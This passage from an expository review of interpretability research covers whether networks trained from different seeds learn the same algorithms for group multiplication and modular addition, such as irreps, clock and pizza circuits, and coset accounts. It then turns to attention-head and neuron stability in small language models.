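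To test whether the network depends on these patterns, Chughtai and colleagues used ablation, which means deleting part of a network's computation and measuring the damage. The intact network had a test loss of about 0.000002, where the loss is the average of −log p and p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Deleting the standard irrep's product ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing evenly among 120 answers. Deleting the sign irrep's product raised it only to 0.0009. Replacing the hidden activity with the exact entries of the matrices made the loss 70 per cent lower than the intact network's, so the activity that the algorithm doesn't account for seems to be mostly noise.

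The characters also explain why the sign irrep helps even though it can't identify a permutation by itself. In the standard irrep, the right answer scores 4, and the closest wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap, score 2. A swap always reverses the sign, so the sign irrep lowers the scores of these wrong answers.

### Different seeds, different irreps

Chughtai and colleagues then trained 56 networks, using four seeds for each combination of seven groups and two architectures. The architectures were the network with a single hidden layer and a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The groups were the cyclic groups C₁₁₃ and C₁₁₈, the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the groups of all permutations of five and six objects (S₅ and S₆), and the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects (A₅). All 56 networks showed signs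 of the same algorithm. In each, a few irreps explained nearly all of the tables that the network uses to read in the group elements.

The evidence is less complete for the logits. On the cyclic groups, the characters explain more than 92 per cent of the logits' variation in every network. On the other groups they often explain only about half, and in one A₅ transformer only a quarter. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to by-products of the approximate multiplication. Other researchers have since proposed an account based on cosets (blocks of related group elements), and separate "clock" and "pizza" algorithms for modular addition.

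The table lists the irreps that the four transformers learned on four of the groups, in the order they learned them. The numbers for C₁₁₃ are frequencies.

| Group | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ | 16, 30, 56 | 43, 53, 52, 49 | 25, 56, 33, 19 | 11, 12, 18 |
| S₅ | sign, standard-sign | sign, standard-sign | sign, standard | sign, standard |
| S₆ | 5d-b | sign, 5d-b | sign, 5d-b | sign, 5d-b |
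| A₅ | 3d-a, 3d-b | 3d-a, 3d-b | 5d-a, 3d-b, 3d-a | standard |

Fifteen of the sixteen networks had test losses below 0.000003, so by that test they were about equally capable. The other, the third A₅ network, had a loss of 0.195. The first and fourth A₅ networks still had no irrep in common. On C₁₁₃, only frequency 56 appeared in more than one transformer. The four single-layer networks each used between 10 and 15 of the 56 available frequencies, and no frequency appeared in all four. On S₆, however, the same five-dimensional irrep appeared in every transformer.

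*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that its main network for modular addition and the networks from four further runs all used the same algorithm, but the number of frequencies varied.

Four seeds are too few to show whether networks learn some irreps more often than others, so Chughtai and colleagues also trained the single-layer network on S₅ with 50 seeds. The learned irreps varied by seed, with sign and standard the most common. The standard-sign irrep and the two five-dimensional irreps each appeared less often, at about the same rate, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most networks learned two irreps, typically sign and standard, but some learned more.

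### Why "simplest first" failed

Chughtai and colleagues had expected that, if strong universality held, networks would prefer simple irreps to complicated ones, and the number of dimensions seemed a reasonable measure of complexity. For S₅, they expected networks to learn no irreps with more than four dimensions, since the smallest faithful irreps have four, and to choose arbitrarily between standard and standard-sign.

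The networks often broke the rule by learning five-dimensional irreps that they didn't need. They also favoured the standard irrep over standard-sign, although the two have the same dimension and standard-sign performs better for a given total size of the weights. Standard-sign performs better because its characters give the highest-scoring wrong answer 1 out of 4, compared with 2 out of 4 in the standard irrep.

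The order of learning was irregular too. Networks trained on S₅ consistently learned the one-dimensional sign irrep first. But of four single-layer networks trained on C₁₁₈, which also has a one-dimensional sign irrep, one learned it first, two learned it seventh, and one never learned it. One A₅ network learned a five-dimensional irrep before any smaller one. On average, networks do learn lower-dimensional irreps earlier and more often, so Chughtai and colleagues leave open the possibility that a better measure of complexity exists. An irrep with more dimensions takes more weights to store but may separate the answers better, and it isn't obvious which of these properties should define simplicity.

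The initial weights may be one reason that dimension misleads. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, each hidden unit almost surely settles on a single irrep (together with its mirror image, if it has one). In principle, a unit can reduce the error more with a low-dimensional irrep. But in the paper's experiments on S₄, the permutations of four objects, more units settled on the higher-dimensional irreps. Random initial weights contain more of them, because an irrep of dimension d takes up d² of the group's dimensions, and training amplifies this initial difference.

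This can't fully explain the S₅ results. The sign irrep accounts for 1 of the 120 dimensions and the six-dimensional irrep for 36, yet networks learned the sign irrep early and never learned the six-dimensional one. The S₅ networks had to generalize from 40 per cent of the table of answers under a penalty on large weights, whereas He and colleagues trained on the complete table, with units that square their input. The need to generalize and the weight penalty probably help determine which irreps last.

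### Weak but not strong universality

Chughtai and colleagues accept weak universality for these tasks because one algorithm, which can use different irreps, describes every network they examined. They reject strong universality because networks with the same architecture and training data differ in which irreps they learn, how many they learn, and in what order. Only two of the six useful circuits appeared in the main S₅ network, so a researcher who had studied it alone would have missed the other four. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that researchers could still compile a "periodic table" of the features that networks may learn, then check which ones a particular network has.

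Their result may depend on the networks being small enough to keep only a few irreps. For a class of commutative groups that includes addition modulo any odd number, He and colleagues prove that each unit is equally likely to settle on any non-trivial irrep. A very wide network then contains all of them in equal shares, so two seeds compute practically the same function. The last column of the modulo 7 table shows this, since a network that uses every frequency has no particular runner-up. On S₅, however, Chughtai and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 units and saw no clear effect on which irreps the networks learned.

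### Reading the outcome from the initial weights

The choice may seem arbitrary only because nobody has found what determines it. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists among its problems for mathematicians the question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the data. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the random initial weights might already determine the choice.

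He and colleagues prove a version of this for addition and similar commutative operations. If a unit's input and output weights start out aligned with each other and equally strong at each frequency, the frequency that starts strongest always comes to dominate, and the others fade exponentially fast. The seed still determines which frequency dominates, but anyone who can see the initial weights can predict it.

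Ordinary training follows this rule only loosely. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) took ten random sets of initial embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for the inputs) for modular addition and trained a network from each set 50 times, varying the other initial weights and the training data. Usually only three to five frequencies survived a run. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. When they artificially made one frequency much stronger at the start, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. This is good evidence that a frequency's initial strength affects whether it survives.

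Ding and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell surviving from dying frequencies by their strength and growth in the first few steps, and it was right 83.8 per cent of the time. That accuracy is less impressive if most of the frequencies in the sample died, because always predicting death would also do well. Sometimes a frequency that started near zero recovered and survived, which they could not explain.

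### Computing the destination from the multiplication table

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) make the bolder claim that one can compute, from the group's multiplication table alone, the subspace where a network's embeddings will end up after training. On S₅, each coordinate of the embedding holds one number for each of the 120 permutations, so it is a point in a 120-dimensional space. They predict that training will concentrate these points in a particular 16-dimensional subspace.

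The calculation starts from the characters, which follow from the table. For an irrep of dimension d in a group of |G| elements, the matrix

P = (d/|G|) Σ χ(g) R(g)

picks out the part of the space that belongs to the irrep. The sum runs over all elements g, χ(g) is the character of g, and R(g) is the matrix that moves each element x to gx. (If the characters are complex numbers, the formula uses their conjugates.) Jeong and colleagues prove that the only subspaces that respect the symmetry of the multiplication task are those built from whole irreps in this way. They then require the chosen irreps to be faithful as a set, and among the faithful sets they prefer the one with the fewest dimensions. For S₅ this leaves a tie between two subspaces of 16 dimensions, which belong to the two four-dimensional irreps, standard and standard-sign.

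The proof does not show that training must end there, so they trained 20 single-layer networks on S₅ to see whether it does. A random embedding has about 13 per cent of its squared size in each of the two subspaces. After training, the median network had 90.5 per cent in the predicted one. All 20 networks broke the tie in favour of the same irrep, regardless of which of the two was stronger at the start. However, eight of them ended with only 33 to 58 per cent in the predicted subspace and still answered every kind of test pair well. The remainder may belong to other irreps, as the S₅ networks that learned three or four irreps suggest.

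Jeong and colleagues also predicted how accurate a network can be if it can't use a faithful irrep. If they confine the embeddings to an unfaithful set of irreps, the network can't tell some elements apart and can do no better than guess among them. With the sign irrep alone, this caps accuracy on S₅ at about 1 in 60. Across 163 such restrictions on various groups and tasks, accuracy levelled off within 3 per cent of the computed ceiling on average. However, these ceilings follow from the missing information and are little help in predicting which solution an unrestricted network will find, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge.

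The timing results bear more directly on training. Confining the embeddings to the predicted subspace from the start cut the median time to reach 95 per cent test accuracy from 64,050 steps to 150, while starting closer to a random subspace of the same size had no effect. The delay τ followed the formula

τ = t₀ + Cα⁻ᵖ

where α is the share of the initial embedding that lies in the right subspace and the other letters are fitted constants. Jeong and colleagues fitted it to networks that they had started closer to the subspace, then used it to predict the median delay of the ordinary networks. The prediction was 63,158 steps, an error of 1.4 per cent. Individual seeds took anywhere from 27,600 to 160,500 steps, so the formula predicts a typical run much better than a particular one. The exponent p also changed from 3.2 to 4.4 with another set of seeds.

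### Is the choice lawful?

For S₅ and this type of network, the choice looks much more predictable than the earlier results suggested. The multiplication table narrows a continuum of subspaces to two, and all 20 training runs ended with the same one. The seed could have mattered in principle, since raising the losing irrep's initial share to 18 per cent reversed the outcome in all ten runs that Jeong and colleagues tried, but random initial weights evidently seldom move that share far enough from 13 per cent to do this. Jeong and colleagues don't know why the same irrep always wins. It may depend on the architecture, since two of the four S₅ transformers in the table above learned standard without standard-sign and the other two learned standard-sign without standard.

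The same calculation gives almost no indication of which frequencies a network will use for addition modulo 113. Each of the 56 frequencies is faithful and has two dimensions, so the calculation ranks them all equally. No other calculation from the multiplication table could distinguish them, because multiplying every number by 2, for example, changes the frequencies but preserves the rule of addition. The choice must therefore depend on the training run, such as its initial weights or its sample of training pairs. It is arbitrary with respect to the task, even if it is largely predictable from the seed.

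The size of a circuit depends less on chance. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 using several learning rules, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes. Every rule that led to generalization produced the same frequency-based algorithm. Under ordinary training, the circuit occupied the equivalent of 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer. When they gave every unit an equally strong learning signal, this rose to 254, and test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. These sizes varied little between seeds.

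Even when the prediction of Jeong and colleagues is correct, it specifies the subspace a network uses but not the circuit. A network could use the 16 dimensions of the standard irrep to multiply matrices or to sort permutations into cosets, so two networks could use the same subspace and still compute their answers differently.

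## Are the differing circuits really different algorithms?

Chughtai and colleagues described all their networks with one algorithm, which multiplies the matrices of an irrep, and found that only the choice of irreps varied with the seed. Researchers who examined similar networks soon reported other algorithms, and later papers have argued that some of these are the same. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about how many details two networks must share to count as running the same algorithm.

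### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and reported that the networks do it in two ways. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. For addition modulo 12 at frequency 1, the circle is a clock face, with each number x at an angle of 30x degrees.

The clock algorithm adds the angles, just as a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Nanda and colleagues had already described it. If the two numbers have angles u and v, their sum sits at the point with coordinates

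cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v  
sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

The network therefore has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other, which is awkward to do with ReLU units. But a transformer also has an attention step, which can do the multiplication because it mixes the inputs in proportions that depend on the inputs themselves.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Modulo 12, the pairs (3, 3), (2, 4) and (1, 5) all add up to 6, and their midpoints lie at 90 degrees, at distances of 1, 0.87 and 0.5 from the centre. The pair (8, 10) also adds up to 6, and its midpoint lies on the same line but on the opposite side of the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint (x, y) is on.

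Because it uses absolute values, |x| − |y| is the same for the opposite points (x, y) and (−x, −y). It is roughly the midpoint's distance from the centre times cos(u + v). Turning the axes by 45 degrees replaces the cosine with the sine. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

With w = 2πk/n for frequency k and modulus n, the two algorithms give an answer c these scores:

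clock: cos(w(a + b − c))  
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is the same for every c, so at a single frequency both algorithms usually rank the answers identically. The exception is when the two numbers being added are directly opposite each other on the circle. Modulo 12, the midpoints of (1, 7) and (2, 8) are both at the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish the two pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get weak scores. Adding frequencies helps because pairs that are nearly opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

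Zhong and colleagues compared two fully accurate transformers, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention always weighted both inputs equally. They measured how each network's scores responded to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. If a network only uses the average of the two embeddings, the two responses should match. Their similarity was 99.4 per cent in the equal-attention network and 33.4 per cent in the ordinary-attention network, as one would expect if the latter multiplies its inputs. When they restricted the equal-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The restricted network got only 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right.

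Zhong and colleagues then trained many more one-layer transformers with attention set between these two extremes. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with more attention mostly learned the clock, with a sharp change in between. Wider networks needed more attention before most of them learned the clock. The architecture therefore strongly influences which algorithm a network learns, whereas the frequencies vary between runs of the same architecture. These results cover only networks that arranged the numbers in circles, which were about a third of the fully accurate one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

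### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more general procedure, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us replace a calculation modulo 91 with separate calculations modulo 7 and modulo 13. If the answer leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both sets is 10. Each set is a coset, which is a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group) with every element shifted by the same amount. Here the subgroups are the multiples of 7 and of 13.

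A unit that follows a wave can pick out cosets. Modulo 6, the wave cos(2π · 2x/6) has the same value within each of the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. This is impossible for a prime modulus such as 7 or 59, which has no useful subgroups. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets as sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a particular frequency.

The sum 3 + 6 = 2 modulo 7, from the previous section, shows how these sets identify an answer. At frequency 1, the answers with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 2 they are 5, 2 and 6, which are neighbours when counting round the circle in steps of 4. At frequency 3 they are 4, 2 and 0. Only 2 belongs to all three sets. A network adds up graded scores rather than intersecting sets, but the right answer still stands out because it scores high at every frequency.

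If a network uses m frequencies, the right answer's total score is m, because each frequency contributes at most 1. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For n = 59, ten frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead of half the maximum score. For n = 5,900, the number rises only to 21. The exact theorem also uses few factors, since a number n has at most log₂ n prime factors. In the experiments, the number of frequencies that networks learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. One exception was a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learned every available frequency.

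They also fitted waves to the units of networks with one to four layers, trained under many settings. In most cases they could replace the units with the fitted waves without reducing accuracy. Modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, all the architectures favoured frequencies that pick out those cosets.

Finding approximate cosets adds little evidence beyond finding waves. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that any unit that follows a wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. The testable claims are that the units follow waves and that the number of frequencies grows so slowly. The result also does not make the clock and pizza circuits identical. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently.

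### Do clock networks exist?

Several of the same researchers later made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the clock does not occur in ordinary training, and that the networks Zhong and colleagues called clocks are pizzas.

Their argument starts from the finding that units in the first hidden layer usually add a wave in a to a wave in b:

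cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ determine where each wave peaks. If φ equals ψ in every unit, two numbers determine the activity of all the units at that frequency before the ReLU. These are cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. Their values across all pairs (a, b) fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the units retain all four coordinates of the two points, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the matching coordinates, a simple linear step, turns the torus into the disc.

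Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the original clock network and found a disc. Two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation among its units at one frequency, as in the pizza network. They found the torus in an architecture that has no attention and receives the two embeddings side by side. Across hundreds of trained networks, they compared where units respond most strongly, using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance was 0.034 between transformers with equal attention and those with ordinary attention, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either type and the side-by-side network.

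This is strong evidence that the first hidden layers of the supposed clocks and pizzas have nearly the same geometry, but it does not show that every step is the same. By the same kind of distance, the two types of transformer differed by 0.77 on how symmetrically they respond to changes in a and b, the measure Zhong and colleagues used to rule out the clock in the equal-attention network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that a few units in the networks with ordinary attention contain the kind of product that the clock requires, so attention apparently does some multiplication. Their own measurements thus fit a pizza with a small contribution from the clock better than they fit two exactly equivalent circuits.

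### Cosets instead of matrices

For permutations, researchers disagree about whether networks multiply matrices at all. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained the same kind of single-layer network as Chughtai and colleagues on S₅ and S₆ and concluded that the network sorts permutations into cosets.

Suppose one rearrangement moves the object in place 5 to place i, and the next moves the object in place j to place 1. Together they move an object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. A pair of units can check this. The first gives the earlier rearrangement the number −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, according to whether i is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. It gives the later one the number 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 according to j. The sum of these two numbers is

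2(i − j)

After the ReLU step, this unit is active only if i is greater than j, while its partner, which uses the opposite signs, is active only if i is less than j. If both are inactive, the object in place 5 has moved to place 1. A network that checks all 25 combinations of starting place and destination can identify the permutation. Each coset here is the set of permutations that move the object in place 5 to a particular place, or that bring an object to place 1 from a particular place. Other units use other subgroups in a similar way.

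Stander and colleagues looked for this pattern in 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆. For more than 99 per cent of the units, the response varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all permutations, and in most cases it hardly varied within a coset at all. Removing the units that lacked this property left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and the other two still scored 98 and 99 per cent.

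Stander and colleagues also tested their account by changing the networks in ways that should have predictable effects if it is right. Reversing the signs of the numbers for only one of the two permutations reduced accuracy to zero, whereas reversing both sets left it at 100 per cent, because opposite numbers still cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lets one unit compute what otherwise takes two, and this reduced the average loss by a factor of about five million. They point out that there is no reason to expect such an improvement under the matrix account.

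Stander and colleagues object that most of the evidence Chughtai and colleagues give for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. For example, the scores in the standard irrep depend only on how many objects abc⁻¹ leaves in place. That number equals the number of objects on which ab and c agree, so a network that counts these agreements produces the same scores up to a constant. The scores therefore can't show whether a network multiplies matrices or counts agreements. Stander and colleagues also looked for stored matrices and for matrix multiplication, and found neither except for the one-dimensional sign irrep.

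This affects how much variety one counts between seeds. Stander and colleagues found coset circuits for one subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, that appeared in either of the two five-dimensional irreps, depending on the run. A researcher who lists irreps would record two circuits, although Stander and colleagues describe the behaviour as identical.

### Shuffled vectors and a test by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that connects the two accounts. The matrices of an irrep can act on a small set of vectors just by rearranging them. For example, the standard irrep of S₅ has a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each matrix rearranges them as its permutation rearranges five objects. For S₄, one such set forms the corners of a tetrahedron.

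In this account, a unit measures where one of the shuffled vectors lies along a fixed direction. The numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example above can be read as the positions of the five vectors along that direction. All permutations that bring the same vector to the same spot get the same number, which explains the cosets, and the numbers come from the irrep's matrices, which explains the characters. The networks therefore use the irrep without doing a general matrix multiplication. An irrep can have more than one set of shuffled vectors, so naming the irrep does not fully specify the circuit.

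Wu and colleagues tested the account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. The simplest proof tries all 14,400 pairs of permutations. If an explanation is correct, a program should be able to use it to skip much of this work. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers in that network, and checks whether the real network is close enough to preserve the lead. The program must never overstate the accuracy, so a poor explanation leads to a low guaranteed accuracy or a slow proof.

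For 45 per cent of the S₅ networks, the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy and ran three times faster than checking every pair. Wu and colleagues could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Such a guarantee is a stricter test than a correlation between scores and characters. But more than half of the networks fell short of it, which suggests that the account still leaves out something that matters in them. A successful proof shows only that one description is enough to guarantee that accuracy, and another description might also be enough.

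McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets explain the networks for every group. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations, which leaves many other groups untested.

### What would count as the same algorithm?

None of these papers defines in general when two networks run the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so they estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether the network's internal activity is more similar to its own variant's than to the other network's. The score is 0 if the variant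 is always closer, and near 1 if it is closer only about half the time, in which case the two networks probably share an explanation.

Sun and Toneva tried the test on networks whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries, and Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, and sorting scored 0.01 against counting. The test therefore measures degrees of similarity, and researchers still have to decide whether two ways of sorting are the same algorithm.

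The test would probably support the finer distinctions between modular addition circuits. Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear map predicts each network's activity from the other's. A linear map can turn a torus into a disc but not a disc into a torus, because the disc does not contain the separate positions of a and b. A linear map also cannot turn waves of frequency 1 into waves of frequency 2. Two networks that follow the scheme of McCracken and colleagues but use different frequencies could therefore fail the test.

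A different measure of similarity would still require choosing a level of detail. Sun and Toneva show this with two extreme cases. An explanation that includes every detail of a network's computation is shared only by an exact copy, while one that includes only the inputs and outputs is shared by every network that gives the same answers. They also cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that one circuit can fit several explanations and one explanation can fit several circuits.

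For modular addition, a natural intermediate level counts networks as the same if relabelling the numbers turns one into the other. Modulo 7, replacing every number x with 4x turns a wave of frequency 2 into a wave of frequency 1, since 2 × 4 = 8 leaves remainder 1. At that level the two networks run the same algorithm, and their shared scheme is evidence for weak universality. But the difference still counts as idiosyncrasy, because the relabelling applies to the numbers in the task and not only to the network's units. Studying either network can show how such networks add, but predicting a particular network's mistakes requires knowing which frequencies it learned in training.

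## Do language models trained from different seeds share their inner parts?

Researchers can list in advance the frequencies a network might use for modular addition, but not the parts a language model might learn. They therefore train the same language model from several seeds and check whether each part of one run has a counterpart that does the same job in another.

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to these numbers. The running total is called the residual stream. Feed-forward units, or neurons, add to it by working on one token at a time, while attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives that token and the ones before it weights that add up to 1. In "Ann dropped the vase because she", a head might give "Ann" a weight of 0.8 at the word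 "she" and spread the rest over the other words. It then copies information from each word in proportion to its weight. The table of weights for a whole text is the head's attention pattern.

### Matching heads between runs

Attention patterns are easy to compare because their rows and columns stand for tokens, which are the same in every run. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used them to compare runs of 26 configurations. Twenty-four were small transformers that varied in number of layers (two, four or eight), heads per layer (8 or 16), training method (one of two) and whether they had feed-forward units. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. The researchers trained 50 runs of each small configuration and five of each GPT-2 version.

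They gave the runs 100 short texts. For each head h in one run, they computed the cosine similarity between its patterns and those of every head in the same layer of another run. This similarity is 1 if two patterns are identical and 0 if they never put weight in the same place. If s(h, j) is the average similarity over the texts, the stability of h across N runs is

S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) Σₙ maxⱼ s(h, j)

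where n runs over the other runs and j over the heads in the matching layer of run n.

In an eight-layer model with eight attention heads per layer, average head stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was near the middle. Allowing a head to match a head in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

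A score of 0.70 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because very different heads can have similar patterns by this measure. Suppose one head spreads its weight evenly over the available tokens and another puts all its weight on the first. Their cosine similarity is 0.68 on a text of five tokens, largely because the first token can attend only to itself and the second has only two options. On a text of 50 tokens, it is 0.30. This may partly explain the paper's finding that stability falls sharply as texts get longer.

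The method also gives higher scores to layers whose heads resemble one another. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers are much alike, while those in the middle are the most distinct. If a layer contains eight near-copies of one head, a similar head in another model can match any of them, and several heads can match the same one. The dip in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect the greater variety of heads to match there.

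When Bali and colleagues deleted heads one at a time, they found that the unstable heads (those without good matches) in later layers tended to matter more to the model's predictions than the stable heads in the same layer. However, the correlations within layers were small and noisy.

The trend with depth doesn't show that more capable models diverge more, because depth is a design choice and the 12-layer models were also trained on different text from the others. Even the largest model in the study is tiny by current standards. Comparing the two training methods, Adam and AdamW, is more informative because the resulting models are nearly equal in capability. AdamW adds weight decay, the gradual shrinking of weights that Das and colleagues studied. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward units, but hardly changed accuracy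 at predicting held-out text.

Weight size seems to be part of the reason. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. This fits the theory of Theiss and colleagues, in which a strong enough preference for small weights removes freedom that the task leaves open.

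The residual stream varied less between seeds than the attention heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to compare it between runs, which measures how closely two runs match in which texts they represent as similar. This score and the cosine similarity of attention patterns are on different scales, so the size of the gap between them means little. But the residual stream could plausibly vary less than the individual heads, since different heads can contribute different amounts to the same sum.

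### How many heads carry an answer?

Attention heads in two models trained from different seeds can have similar attention patterns and still copy different information. Interchange interventions test more directly what a component does. The researcher runs a network on two inputs with different correct answers, copies the activity of some components from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes to match the second input. If it does, those components carry the information that determines the answer.

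He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, applied this test to 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each. The networks read six binary digits and report after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For example, after a network reads 110, which has an even number of 1s, the researcher replaces the activity of some units with their activity after 100, which has an odd number. The network then reads 011. If the replaced units track whether the count is odd or even, the network's final answer should be "odd", because adding two 1s to an odd count leaves it odd.

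If μ(S) is the share of such tests in which replacing the set of units S produces the second input's answer, circuit size at a threshold τ is

M(τ) = the size of the smallest S for which μ(S) > τ

All 30 networks had perfect accuracy on the task. At a threshold of 0.9, ten of them needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

The language models had to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". He, Wu and colleagues copied the outputs of chosen heads at the last token from one version of the sentence to the other. They tested OpenAI's released GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in seed. The table gives the percentage of 2,048 prompt pairs in which copying the best set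 of heads changed the answer. A head's name gives its layer and then its number within the layer.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6 | 7.2 | 46.6 | 90.5 | 8.10, 8.6, 7.9 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2 | 42.3 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 10.10, 8.4 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9 | 37.5 | 90.7 | 99.2 | 10.7, 8.0 |
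| Seed 81 | 99.7 | 47.7 | 97.5 | 99.9 | 10.5, 8.7 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5 | 31.4 | 90.5 | 99.0 | 10.0, 8.6 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8 | 29.0 | 95.6 | 99.7 | 9.0, 8.7 |

Each of the five seeds needs two heads to reach the 90 per cent threshold. Only OpenAI's model, which was trained with a different recipe, needs three. At 95 per cent, only seeds 49 and 343 need a third head among the five seeds. The standard error for 2,048 pairs is about 0.7 percentage points, and three of the results are so close to 90 per cent that another sample of prompts could put them below it.

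The choice of heads is more regular than it looks from these counts. In each of the five seeds, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads clears the 90 per cent threshold, and that pair always has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so these could be the same two heads under different labels. He, Wu and colleagues did not compare what the paired heads do, and their method finds only the heads that carry the answer at the last token, not the whole circuit.

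Circuit size can also change within a single run. In one seed model, the circuit at the 95 per cent threshold went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, while task accuracy stayed between 97.3 and 99.2 per cent. A difference of one head between two finished models may therefore depend on when training stopped.

Small samples of prompts can create further differences that aren't real. When the best set of heads fell half a percentage point short of being sufficient, the researchers wrongly judged a set sufficient 38 per cent of the time if they estimated success rates from 100 prompts. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16 per cent of the time.

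In the Qwen2.5 family, He, Wu and colleagues found no steady trend with model size in the number of attention heads needed to recall a country's capital. The task takes three heads in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, two in the 1.5-billion model and three in the 3-billion model. All three models were at least 99.9 per cent accurate on the task.

### From neurons to features

Individual neurons match between seeds much less often than heads do. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly every pair of neurons was correlated over 100 million tokens, using five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. These universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Some turned off attention heads, and others changed how certain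 the model was about the next token.

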